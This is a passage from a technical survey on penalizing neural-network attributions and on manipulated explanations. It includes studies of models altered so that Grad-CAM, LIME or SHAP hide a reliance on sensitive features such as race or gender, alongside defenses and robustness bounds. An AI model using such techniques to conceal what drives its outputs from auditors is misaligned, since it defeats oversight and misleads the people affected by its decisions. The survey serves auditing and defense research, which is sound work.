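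Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, added a penalty to the ordinary task loss. One version is a masked attribution penalty with a target of zero, but the mask covers the pixels with the highest attributions in the original network, which are the evidence it seems to need most. They fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet, then counted how often the attribution of those pixels fell below a threshold on 10,000 validation images. The table gives the results of penalizing Grad-CAM. The LRP column shows how often LRP attributions, which weren't penalized, also changed.

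| Network | Grad-CAM changed | LRP changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96.0% | 30.9% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 5.3% | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.3% | 1.9% | 74.4% | 73.1% |

Heo, Joo and Moon tested whether the fine-tuned DenseNet121 still used the pixels that the penalty had removed from its heatmap. They disturbed each image a little at a time, starting with the pixels ranked highest in a heatmap, and tracked how the prediction weakened. When they followed the original heatmap's ranking, the predictions of the original and fine-tuned networks weakened almost identically. When they followed the new heatmap's ranking, both networks' predictions weakened less than when the pixels were disturbed in random order. The fine-tuned network therefore still relied on the removed pixels. The disturbed images are unnatural, but that applies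 equally to both networks.

This is strong evidence against the third premise, but the networks' situation differed from the X-ray classifier's. Their masks covered useful information, so ignoring it would have raised the task loss more than changing only the heatmap did. The X-ray classifier may be able to stop using a hospital token more easily, because the lungs also carry information about the disease.

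The LRP column also suggests that a held-out attribution would often have exposed the change, though it wouldn't always have done so. In another version, the penalty moved ResNet50's LRP scores to the border of the image. Heatmaps changed as intended on 83% of the images for LRP, 81% for plain gradients and 42% for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's heatmaps were harder to change because it averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Altering them convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy by about ten percentage points.

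In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) used the method closest to an ordinary attribution penalty. They continued training already trained networks with the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on that loss's gradient with respect to one sensitive feature, such as gender. The combined loss had no term for matching the old outputs and no false target. They used four tabular datasets, on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending.

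On the income data, the penalty made gender look unimportant under all six attribution methods tested. Gender's average rank, where a higher number means less important, went from 3.9 to 11.4 under integrated gradients, from 4.5 to 12.0 under SHAP and from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME. None of these three methods was part of the loss. Fitting the training data better also shrinks the gradient of the loss, but for all the features together, so it can't explain the change in rank.

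However, between 7% and 19% of test predictions changed across the four datasets, and average accuracy fell by two to six percentage points. Some of these changes may reflect a real drop in reliance on the sensitive feature. Dimanov and colleagues argue that the networks still used the feature, because they were more accurate than networks trained with it held constant. This evidence is indirect, whereas switching the feature in each record and counting the changed predictions would measure reliance itself. Six measures of fairness between groups did not change in a consistent direction, so the feature's lower rank did not show whether the predictions had become fairer.

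### Attributions computed from unrealistic inputs

LIME and SHAP don't need gradients. LIME runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of a record, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as attributions. SHAP usually computes marginal Shapley values by running the model on inputs that combine feature values from different records. Both methods' attributions therefore depend largely on the model's outputs for records that don't look real.

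In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) started with classifiers that used only race, or only gender, to make their predictions. They then built versions that behave like the originals on real records but use an innocuous feature on records that look artificial. The attributions mostly describe the behavior on artificial-looking records, which the people affected by the predictions never encounter.

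The table gives the results on held-out records. The first column of figures shows how often the innocuous feature ranked first under LIME, and the second shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first under SHAP. The last two columns show how often the altered classifiers made the same predictions as the originals.

| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same prediction, LIME version | Same prediction, SHAP version |
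|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For LIME, the outputs on held-out records stayed the same. For SHAP they did not, and a classifier that changes a quarter of its predictions no longer behaves quite like the original biased one. SHAP's attributions were also harder to manipulate when the altered classifiers used two innocuous features instead of one. Race stopped being the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of Communities and Crime records. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the efficiency axiom, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one accounts for the output.

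The effect depends on the altered classifiers being able to tell artificial records from real ones. When they couldn't do this reliably, both methods ranked race first again. This is a reason to compute attributions from realistic inputs.

These classifiers were built to mislead, unlike a network trained in good faith with an attribution penalty. They show that such functions exist and are simple enough for ordinary software to represent, but not that gradient descent on a penalty would find them.

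### Altered inputs

Attributions can also be changed by altering the input instead of the model. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) added barely visible changes to photographs so that a network's heatmap for one image, such as a dog, matched its heatmap for another, such as a cat. They tested 100 images with each of six attribution methods. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

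Attributions can change while the output stays the same because the model's function is curved. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the credit from one feature to the other, because the function has a kink where the two are equal. ReLU networks have many kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for networks with smooth activation functions, the change in the gradient's direction between two inputs with the same output is at most the largest curvature times the distance between them, measured along the surface of equal output.

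Their remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the attribution. In the example, a suitable amount of smoothing gives gradients of about (0.50, 0.50) at both points. But these stable gradients describe a different function from the model, one that outputs about 1.69 at (1, 0.99) instead of 1.

For a penalty on attributions, altered models matter more than altered inputs, because training changes the model's parameters, not the images. Attributions can also be vulnerable to one kind of change without the other. In the loan example, the gradient of the score is the same for every applicant, so changing an applicant's data cannot alter it, but the bank could still change the attributions by rewriting the model.

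### Defenses and their limits

The data determine only the slopes along the manifold, so Anders and colleagues propose discarding the others by projecting the gradient onto the directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, this removes the part of the weights that points along (0, 0.4, −1), the direction that breaks the tax rule.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
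| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Either one, after projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

The two models now have the same attributions, and gender again has the largest. On images, projection largely removed the 42. Training a network directly against the projected attributions changed them much less than such training changed ordinary attributions.

The method needs an estimate of the manifold around each input. For Fashion-MNIST, a flat surface fitted to similar training images was enough. CIFAR-10 has too few similar images for that, so Anders and colleagues trained additional networks to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe doing the same for ImageNet as expensive and challenging. Projection also doesn't reveal the cubic gender term, because that term's slope is already zero at every real applicant.

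Projected gradients are a poor choice for the penalty itself. In the earlier data where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both project to (½, ½). A penalty on the second feature would be the same for both models, so it couldn't move a network from the shortcut to the real feature.

Conditional Shapley values have the same strength and weakness, because they too depend only on outputs for real data. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) recommends them as a defense. They would expose the cubic gender term, since the scores of real men and women still differ by 1.8. But they are hard to estimate, and the paper uses two methods. One uses a generative network to fill in the missing features, and the same network works for any model of the same data. The other uses a network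 that predicts the model's average output directly from the known features. This direct method was more accurate in all the paper's tests, but its network must be retrained for every model. On data with ten yes-or-no features, where Frye and colleagues could also calculate the answer from the records, the direct method's error was 0.0441, against a minimum possible of 0.0436. Radiographs don't allow such a check, so an auditor would have to trust the additional network.

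Other defenses change how the model is trained so that its attributions are more stable. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce curvature by keeping the weights small, using smooth activation functions and penalizing second derivatives. On CIFAR-10, combining these methods kept heatmaps most similar when they added random noise to the images. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, avoid second derivatives by training on extra inputs around each image, with outputs chosen to keep the gradient's direction steady. Under the strongest untargeted manipulation they tried on Fashion-MNIST, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after was 0.69, compared with 0.54 for smooth activations alone. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) widens the gaps between the features'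 scores so that small changes are less likely to reorder them.

All three protect against altered inputs. They don't stop someone from altering the model, as the loan example shows, since a linear score has no curvature at all. But low curvature does help a trainer who uses a gradient penalty in good faith. Suppose the slope with respect to a feature is zero at both ends of an interval of length $L$, and the second derivative never exceeds $H$ in size in between. Then the output can change by at most

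$$\frac{H L^2}{4}$$

from one end to the other. Gender runs from −1 to 1, so $L$ is 2 and the change is at most $H$. Hiding a difference of 1.8 therefore takes a second derivative of at least 1.8 somewhere, and training that keeps it below 0.1 would limit the difference to 0.1. The limit has to hold over the whole interval. A penalty on second derivatives at the training inputs doesn't guarantee that, and it does nothing in a ReLU network, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

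Many attribution methods erase part of an image and observe the effect on the output, but a network that has never seen such images can respond to them unreliably. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) fine-tune the network so that erasing irrelevant regions leaves its output almost unchanged, which makes the erased images a fair test of what it uses. Their method defines a region as irrelevant if it carries no information about the label. A hospital token, or sand behind a camel, therefore counts as relevant if it helps to predict the label. The method could make attributions reveal such a shortcut more reliably, but it wouldn't remove it.

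### Are the altered attributions false?

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Heo, Joo and Moon call the new heatmaps "wrong", and their pixel test supports this. Frye and colleagues argue more generally that two models with identical outputs on the data "possess the same gender bias", so an attribution that distinguishes them is misleading. The opposing view, based on the case for intervening on a model's inputs, is that the altered model is a different function and its attributions describe it correctly. The weight of −1,000 on taxes is accurate because the score would rise by 1 if someone with the same income paid 0.001 less in tax. No such person exists under the tax rule, however, so this fact is irrelevant to every real applicant.

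Frye and colleagues' main experiment can support either view. They trained a network on census records of 49,000 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to penalize any change in its output when the recorded sex was switched. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the records and was just as accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional value was about as large as before. The researchers present this as hidden dependence on sex.

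But their penalty acted on the network's reliance on sex, not on an attribution. If switching a person's sex no longer changes the output, the network doesn't rely on sex, and a marginal value of zero is correct. The network may still get the same information from other features, such as whether a person is listed as a husband or a wife. That would violate the fifth premise, not the third. The high agreement might also mean that sex had decided few of the original predictions. Frye and colleagues say that conditional values represent dependence on a feature's "information content" rather than the model's algebraic dependence on the feature. A trainer may care about either kind of dependence.

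Frye and colleagues also tested how far unrealistic inputs distort marginal Shapley values. They generated data with 20 correlated features and made outliers by shifting the first five. A standard outlier detector found every outlier. Marginal Shapley values failed to give the shifted features the five highest scores in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. However, this test defines the correct answer by what makes a point unusual in the data, and the detector may have responded more to some other feature.

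The definition of reliance settles some of these cases because it requires a stated set of inputs. In the loan example, men and women occur at every income, so switching an applicant's gender produces another realistic applicant. The outputs on real data therefore determine the model's reliance on gender, and an attribution that makes it look negligible is misleading. In the census data, a woman listed as a husband may never occur, so the outputs on real records don't determine what the network would output for one, and someone has to decide whether that output matters.

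Two X-ray classifiers can agree on every training image and still disagree on radiographs with another hospital's token. This disagreement matters because those radiographs are among the relevant inputs, but attributions that depend only on outputs for the training data would be identical for both networks.

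## Whether a low attribution at the training inputs holds elsewhere

Suppose every training input has $x_2$ equal to 0 or 1, and a model outputs

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x_2 - 0.5)}}$$

The output is 0.00005 when $x_2$ is 0 and 0.99995 when it is 1, so $x_2$ decides the prediction. But the gradient at both values is only about 0.0009, so a penalty on its square is less than one millionth. Halfway between them, where there are no training inputs, the gradient is 5. The fourth premise, that a low attribution at the training inputs carries over to other inputs, is therefore false for this model. Integrated gradients would reveal the reliance on $x_2$, because at $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of 0, they give it an attribution of 0.9999.

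A gradient penalty can even push a model in this direction. The table replaces the 20 in the formula with other weights.

| Weight | Output at $x_2 = 1$ | Gradient at $x_2 = 1$ | Gradient at $x_2 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 5 |

The penalty pushes the weight down when the weight is below about 3. Above that, a larger weight makes the curve flatter at the training inputs, so the penalty and the task loss both push the weight up.

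Some gradient penalties would catch this model. Ross and colleagues penalize the gradient of the log-probabilities, which is about 20 in size at both training values. But a network can flatten its score as well as its probability. Two ReLU units are enough:

$$s(x) = 20\big[\max(0, 2x_2 - 0.5) - \max(0, 2x_2 - 1.5)\big] - 10$$

This score is −10 at $x_2 = 0$ and 10 at $x_2 = 1$, which gives the same two probabilities as before. Its gradient is exactly zero at both points, so the gradient of any function of the score is zero there too.

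### New inputs and changed inputs

In one sense, a low attribution does carry over. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, consider a model that satisfies a constraint on its attributions at $k$ randomly sampled inputs. They measure violations with a loss that is zero when the model meets the constraint. If this loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its average over new inputs from the same distribution is at most

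$$2R_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}$$

$R_k$ measures how flexible the class of possible violation losses is. When $R_k$ is large, the bound guarantees little. With 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.047.

Checking gradients on new inputs from the same distribution protects a trainer against a model that has only memorized where its gradients must be small. It doesn't help with the example above, because the new inputs also have $x_2$ at 0 or 1, where the gradient is small. The model's reliance on $x_2$ depends on how much the output changes when $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, which is the integral of the gradient over that interval. A low gradient on new radiographs from the same hospitals therefore doesn't limit the effect of swapping in another hospital's token.

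### Smoothing the whole model

If a model's slope can't change quickly, the model can't be flat at the training inputs and steep between them. The earlier bound of $HL^2/4$ implies that an output that rises by 1 between flat points at $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ must have a second derivative of at least 4 in magnitude somewhere between them.

Heo and colleagues argue that gradient penalties depend on smoothing of this kind. They analyze a Gaussian process, a method that starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it with data. Each feature has a length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. Let $r$ be the expected value of one over the squared length scale, so that a small $r$ means a smooth function. Besides the labels, they give the method the information that the gradient with respect to $x_2$, the shortcut, is zero at every training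 point. Their theorem states that changing $x_2$ by $\delta$ still changes the function by at least

$$2\delta r \cdot \Theta\big(x_1^2 x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the order of". The only way to make this small for all inputs is to make $r$ small.

The theorem is more convincing as an argument about smoothness than as a numerical bound. The bound grows with the sixth power of $x_2$, whereas a function fitted in this way returns to zero far from the data. The proof also replaces some terms with approximations. But the bound's dependence on smoothness agrees with the calculation from second derivatives.

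The drawback of smoothing is that it usually applies to every feature. A separate length scale for the shortcut would solve this, but deep networks have no such setting. Trainers instead use weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of all the weights, which also makes it harder for the network to respond to the features it should use.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Heo and colleagues derive a limit on how much the output can change, proportional to the sum of the squared weights times the size of the change in the input. A limit of this form follows from the size of the weights alone, so it holds for any such network, with or without a gradient penalty.

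Their experiment with points in a plane, described earlier, shows the same dependence. The network trained with a gradient penalty but no weight decay had a boundary that curved between the training points. Strong weight decay straightened it. Another network, trained on perturbed inputs, had a nearly vertical boundary even without weight decay.

### Penalizing the worst loss nearby

To train on perturbed inputs, Heo and colleagues change the masked features directly and penalize the resulting loss:

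$$\min_\theta \sum_k \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y^{(k)}\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)} + \epsilon \odot m^{(k)}), y^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

The vector $\epsilon$ changes each masked feature by at most $\kappa$, the mask $m^{(k)}$ keeps the other features fixed, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The formula penalizes reliance on the masked features directly, without using an attribution, at inputs within distance $\kappa$ of the training data.

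The maximum is hard to compute, so they try three substitutes:

- Average the loss over random perturbations.
- Search for a bad perturbation by taking several gradient steps that increase the loss. This can miss the worst one.
- Compute an upper limit on the loss over all allowed perturbations, using intervals.

They also prove a bound for this kind of training. Let $C$ be the largest distance, measured along $x_2$, from any input to the nearest input where training has achieved a low loss. Then changing $x_2$ changes the function by at most $2Cr\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance from any input to the training data along $x_2$ and $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value. Smoothing still reduces the bound, but so does better coverage, which means the trainer doesn't have to smooth the whole model. The bound omits the small loss that remains at the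 covered inputs.

Random perturbations work poorly when many masked features carry the same signal. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that all equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. If training adds noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets a weight of

$$\frac{K}{K + D}$$

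and each irrelevant feature gets $1/(K + D)$. With $D = 90$ and $K = 10$, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.1 and the irrelevant ones share the other 0.9. The noise does little because it is independent for each feature. The average of the 90 noisy copies has a variance of only 1/90, so it predicts the label better than the relevant feature, whose variance is 1/10.

A gradient penalty has the same weakness. In a linear model with a squared-error loss, adding noise with variance 1 to the masked features raises the average loss by the sum of the squared masked weights, which is a gradient penalty with $\lambda = 1$. Spreading a weight of 0.9 evenly over 90 copies of a feature reduces that sum from 0.81 to 0.009. A stronger penalty helps, and with $\lambda = 100$ the relevant feature's weight rises to 0.92. Training against the true worst-case perturbation avoids the weakness, because that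 perturbation moves all 90 copies in the same direction and changes the output as much as it would with a single feature of weight 0.9. However, the worst case is hard to find in a deep network.

### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a region around each training input. Their method, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), adds this term for each example:

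$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \big\|m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x + m \odot \xi)\big\|_2$$

The perturbation $\xi$ changes only the masked features, so the trainer can use a fairly large radius $\varepsilon$ without forcing the model to be flat in the features it needs.

The table shows how far the region must reach for the sigmoid model with a weight of 20. It gives the worst loss and the largest gradient within each radius of a training input with $x_2 = 1$ and label 1.

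| Radius | Worst loss | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

Neither penalty has much effect at a radius of 0.25. At 0.5, the regions around 0 and 1 meet in the middle, and both penalties capture the steep part of the curve.

If the masked gradient is at most $\delta^*$ everywhere in the region, then changing the masked features within it moves the output by at most $\delta^* \varepsilon$, since the change can't exceed the largest slope times the distance. Ghitu and colleagues state a weaker limit, $\delta^*\varepsilon(1 + \varepsilon/2)$. Their proof assumes that a bounded gradient implies a bounded second derivative, which the simpler argument above doesn't need. The assumption is false in general, since the function $\sin(100x)/100$ has slopes of at most 1 but second derivatives of up to 100.

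R4 has three variants, again because the exact maximum is too hard to compute. The sampled variant tries random perturbations and keeps the largest value, and the adversarial variant searches for the maximum with gradient steps. Both can underestimate it. The certified variant uses intervals to compute an upper limit, which can be higher than the true maximum but never lower.

However, the paper's formulas for these variants measure how much the gradient changes within the region, while the objective penalizes how large it gets. For example, the model $f(x) = x_2$ has a gradient of 1 with respect to $x_2$ everywhere, so a penalty on the change alone would be zero even though the model depends only on $x_2$. Penalizing the gradient at the training input as well would fix this.

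### Certified bounds

The certified variant uses a method from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022). The method replaces each input with an interval, such as 0 to 1, and computes an interval for every unit in the network that is guaranteed to contain all the values the unit can take on those inputs. It then does the same for the backward pass to get an interval for each gradient.

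The two ReLU units from the earlier example, without the scaling, show the procedure:

$$g(x_2) = \max(0, 2x_2 - 0.5) - \max(0, 2x_2 - 1.5)$$

If $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the intervals gives −0.5 to 1.5 for $g$, although its true range is 0 to 1. The intervals are too wide because the method treats the units as independent. Each unit has slope 2 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the interval for the gradient of $g$ is −2 to 2, although the true gradient is always 0 or 2. The bound of 2 on the gradient's size is correct, and it reveals the steep section, which does not show up in the gradients at 0 and 1.

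The calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes. But the errors accumulate over layers, and in large networks the intervals can become too wide to be useful.

Wicker and colleagues also train networks to keep the gradient intervals narrow. If an interval shrinks to a single value, the gradient is constant in the region and the network is linear there. Narrow intervals make the gradient at a training input an accurate guide to the gradients at inputs around it, though they don't by themselves reduce reliance. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each 0.01 increase in the region's radius. On small medical images, training with a radius of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 5% for skin conditions and 3% for pneumonia. The regions in these experiments allowed every pixel to vary. A region that includes swapping a hospital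 token needs a much larger radius, but only on the masked pixels.

Certificates for other attribution methods give weaker guarantees about reliance. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and recompute the heatmap each time. If a pixel is among the top $K$% in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the heatmaps, its smoothed classification as important is guaranteed for every image within a distance of

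$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The same rule certifies pixels as unimportant. The method works with any attribution method and with networks trained on ImageNet, which are too large for interval bounds.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the distance is 0.17, but turning a ten-pixel token from black to white moves the image by √10, or about 3.2. The certificate also concerns a pixel's rank, so it doesn't limit how much the output changes when the pixel changes. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and proposes a probabilistic guarantee that needs less smoothing.

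### Accuracy on the worst group

Ghitu and colleagues compared these methods on several datasets with known shortcuts. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. Decoy MNIST is the set of digits with gray squares. ISIC is the set of skin-lesion photographs in which only benign lesions have colored patches. Plant contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, which ordinary networks classify using the background. The table gives percentages with standard deviations across training runs.

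| Training method | Decoy MNIST | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Interval limit on the loss, plus gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| R4, sampled | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| R4, certified | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

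R4's clearest improvement is on Decoy MNIST, although the ordinary gradient penalty already achieves most of that gain. On ISIC, the sampled variant did best, and the certified variant's spread overlaps with the gradient penalty's. On Plant, results for the gradient penalty and the sampled variant varied so much between runs that their averages are not very informative. The certified variant was more accurate and more consistent there. No variant was best on all three datasets.

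R4 also works on text if the trainer swaps words instead of changing pixel values. Ghitu and colleagues added "spielberg" to the start of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% ± 19.7 with a gradient penalty and 83.0% ± 12.3 with the adversarial variant of R4.

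Heo and colleagues tested the fourth premise more directly by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the backgrounds of the leaf photographs and measuring worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Noise level 1 | Noise level 10 | Noise level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.5% | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1% | 53.4% | 34.8% |
| Gradient penalty plus adversarial perturbations | 67.2% | 60.6% | 50.8% |

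The gradient penalty alone did about as well as the penalty combined with adversarial perturbations when there was little noise, but 16 percentage points worse at the highest noise level. We would expect this if a low gradient protects against small changes in the background but not large ones.

Perturbation training didn't completely remove the reliance on colored patches either. On ISIC, Heo and colleagues replaced the patches in benign images with each image's average color. Average accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with adversarial perturbations, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval limits, with standard deviations of about 17 points after the replacement.

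On ISIC, the gradient penalty also lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%, while raising accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%. Adding adversarial perturbations to the gradient penalty gave 70.4% on cancerous lesions and 69.6% on benign lesions without patches.

Combining a gradient penalty with adversarial perturbations helped most on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half of the image. Worst-group accuracy was 46.2% with the penalty alone, 51.4% with the perturbations alone and 95.8% with both. An integrated-gradients penalty reached only 17.6%, even though integrated gradients would reveal the feature's influence in the sigmoid example.

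Heo and colleagues looked at the gradients to explain why the combination works. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had flattened the network's response to both. After training with interval limits, the decoy's gradient was much larger, at 6.7, but only 5% of the digit's. The first network had therefore learned to ignore the decoy less well than its small gradient suggested.

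### Weight decay, network size and masks

Some of the gains credited to gradient penalties may come from weight decay. Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of Decoy MNIST training images that had masks and kept all other settings fixed. For the gradient penalty and most other methods, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, but it fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. They suggest that weight decay may have controlled reliance on the shortcut more than the penalties did, which fits Heo and colleagues' argument about smoothing. The certified variant used no weight decay on this dataset and lost its accuracy only when no training images had masks, so its result is better evidence that the penalty itself works.

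In another experiment, Ghitu and colleagues reduced the weight decay in proportion to the share of masked images. Accuracy with the gradient penalty then fell sharply as fewer images had masks, while accuracy with R4 fell less. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of having fewer masks from the effect of reducing the weight decay.

The certified variant works only for small networks. Its Decoy MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 512 units, and accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added layers. They didn't report certified results for the film reviews, which used the language model BERT, or for ImageNet photographs, which used the image network ResNet-18. On the photographs, they compared the effects of adding noise to relevant and irrelevant regions, with a higher score meaning less dependence on the irrelevant ones. The score was 48.5 with ordinary training, 51.6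 with a gradient penalty and 68.5 with the adversarial variant, but they didn't report the spread. Larger networks therefore seem to benefit from R4, although the adversarial variant doesn't guarantee that its search finds the largest gradient.

All of these methods need someone to mark the features that the model should ignore. Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 can work with masks on only 20% of the training examples, and that the quality of the masks matters more than their number. Masks that were too small did little harm, while masks that were too large did the most because they also penalized relevant features. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao (2023) tested an easier form of annotation, boxes drawn around objects, including cases where only 1% of the images had boxes.

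Automatic masks need no manual annotation, but they may not identify shortcuts. Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, train a second network to draw the masks while the classifier learns. This network is trained to select regions that make the classifier confident in the correct label when the rest of the image is hidden. They found that classifiers were more accurate when image backgrounds were blurred using these masks than when they were blurred using a general-purpose segmentation model. But, as with Bhalla and colleagues' method, a hospital token that helps to predict the label can count as relevant, and the penalty would then not apply to it.

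## When another feature carries the same information

The fifth premise, that the model does not get a penalized feature's information from other features, can fail even when the penalty has ended the model's reliance on that feature. This happens when the inputs include a proxy feature, which largely predicts the penalized feature's value. For example, most regions of a radiograph identify the hospital, so they are proxies for the token.

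### How the weight moves

Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, use a simulated example that shows the problem in a linear model. Five normally distributed features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The features $x_4$ and $x_5$ have a correlation of 0.9, and the others are independent. The label is

$$y = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 4x_4 + 10x_5$$

Least squares recovers these weights exactly. If we force the weight on $x_5$ to zero and refit the model, the best weight on $x_4$ rises from 4 to 4 + 10 × 0.9 = 13, because the average value of $x_5$ for a given $x_4$ is $0.9x_4$. The remaining error comes from the part of $x_5$ that $x_4$ doesn't predict, and its variance is 10² × (1 − 0.9²) = 19. The error variance would be 100 if $x_4$'s weight had stayed at 4, so $x_4$ recovers 81% of the variance that $x_5$ had contributed.

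The table compares four models. The fourth column shows how much the average output rises when $x_5$ is one unit higher and the other features vary with it as they do in the data. The label's total variance is 202.

| Model | Weight on $x_4$ | Weight on $x_5$ | Rise in average output per unit of $x_5$ | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 4 | 10 | 13.6 | 0 |
| $x_5$ set to zero, then refitted | 13 | 0 | 11.7 | 19 |
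| $x_5$ set to zero, not refitted | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 100 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 188 |

The refitted model does not rely on $x_5$ at all, but people with a higher $x_5$ still get much higher outputs, by 11.7 per unit of $x_5$ instead of 13.6.

The weight moves because $x_4$ and $x_5$ are correlated beyond what the label explains. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyzes the opposite case, in which shortcuts are independent of each other once the label is known. In logistic regression, removing one such shortcut leaves the weights on the others unchanged. (Alavi removes shortcuts by randomizing them in the training inputs, without an attribution penalty.)

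Accuracy on some subgroups can still fall. Suppose the real feature adds 1 to the score of the correct label, and two shortcuts add 1.5 and 1 when they are right and subtract the same amounts when they are wrong. If only the larger shortcut is wrong, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the model is correct. Removing the smaller shortcut lowers the total to −0.5, so the model is now wrong, even though it has not shifted weight to another feature. When both shortcuts are wrong, which is the worst case, the same change raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5. A drop in accuracy on one subgroup is therefore weak evidence that a penalized model has started relying on a proxy.

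Weight decay, which helps gradient penalties to hold between training inputs, can make the problem with proxies worse. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, point out that general penalties on weights can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that is correlated with it. A penalty on absolute weights may keep either one. A penalty on squared weights can increase the weight on a shortcut when features are correlated, although they state that it never does. Suppose the label is $10x_5$ and $x_4$ is the shortcut, again with a correlation of 0.9. Least squares gives $x_4$ a weight of 0. Adding the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error raises that weight to 2.8 and reduces the weight on $x_5$ from 10 to 3.7.

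### Penalizing the conditional Shapley value

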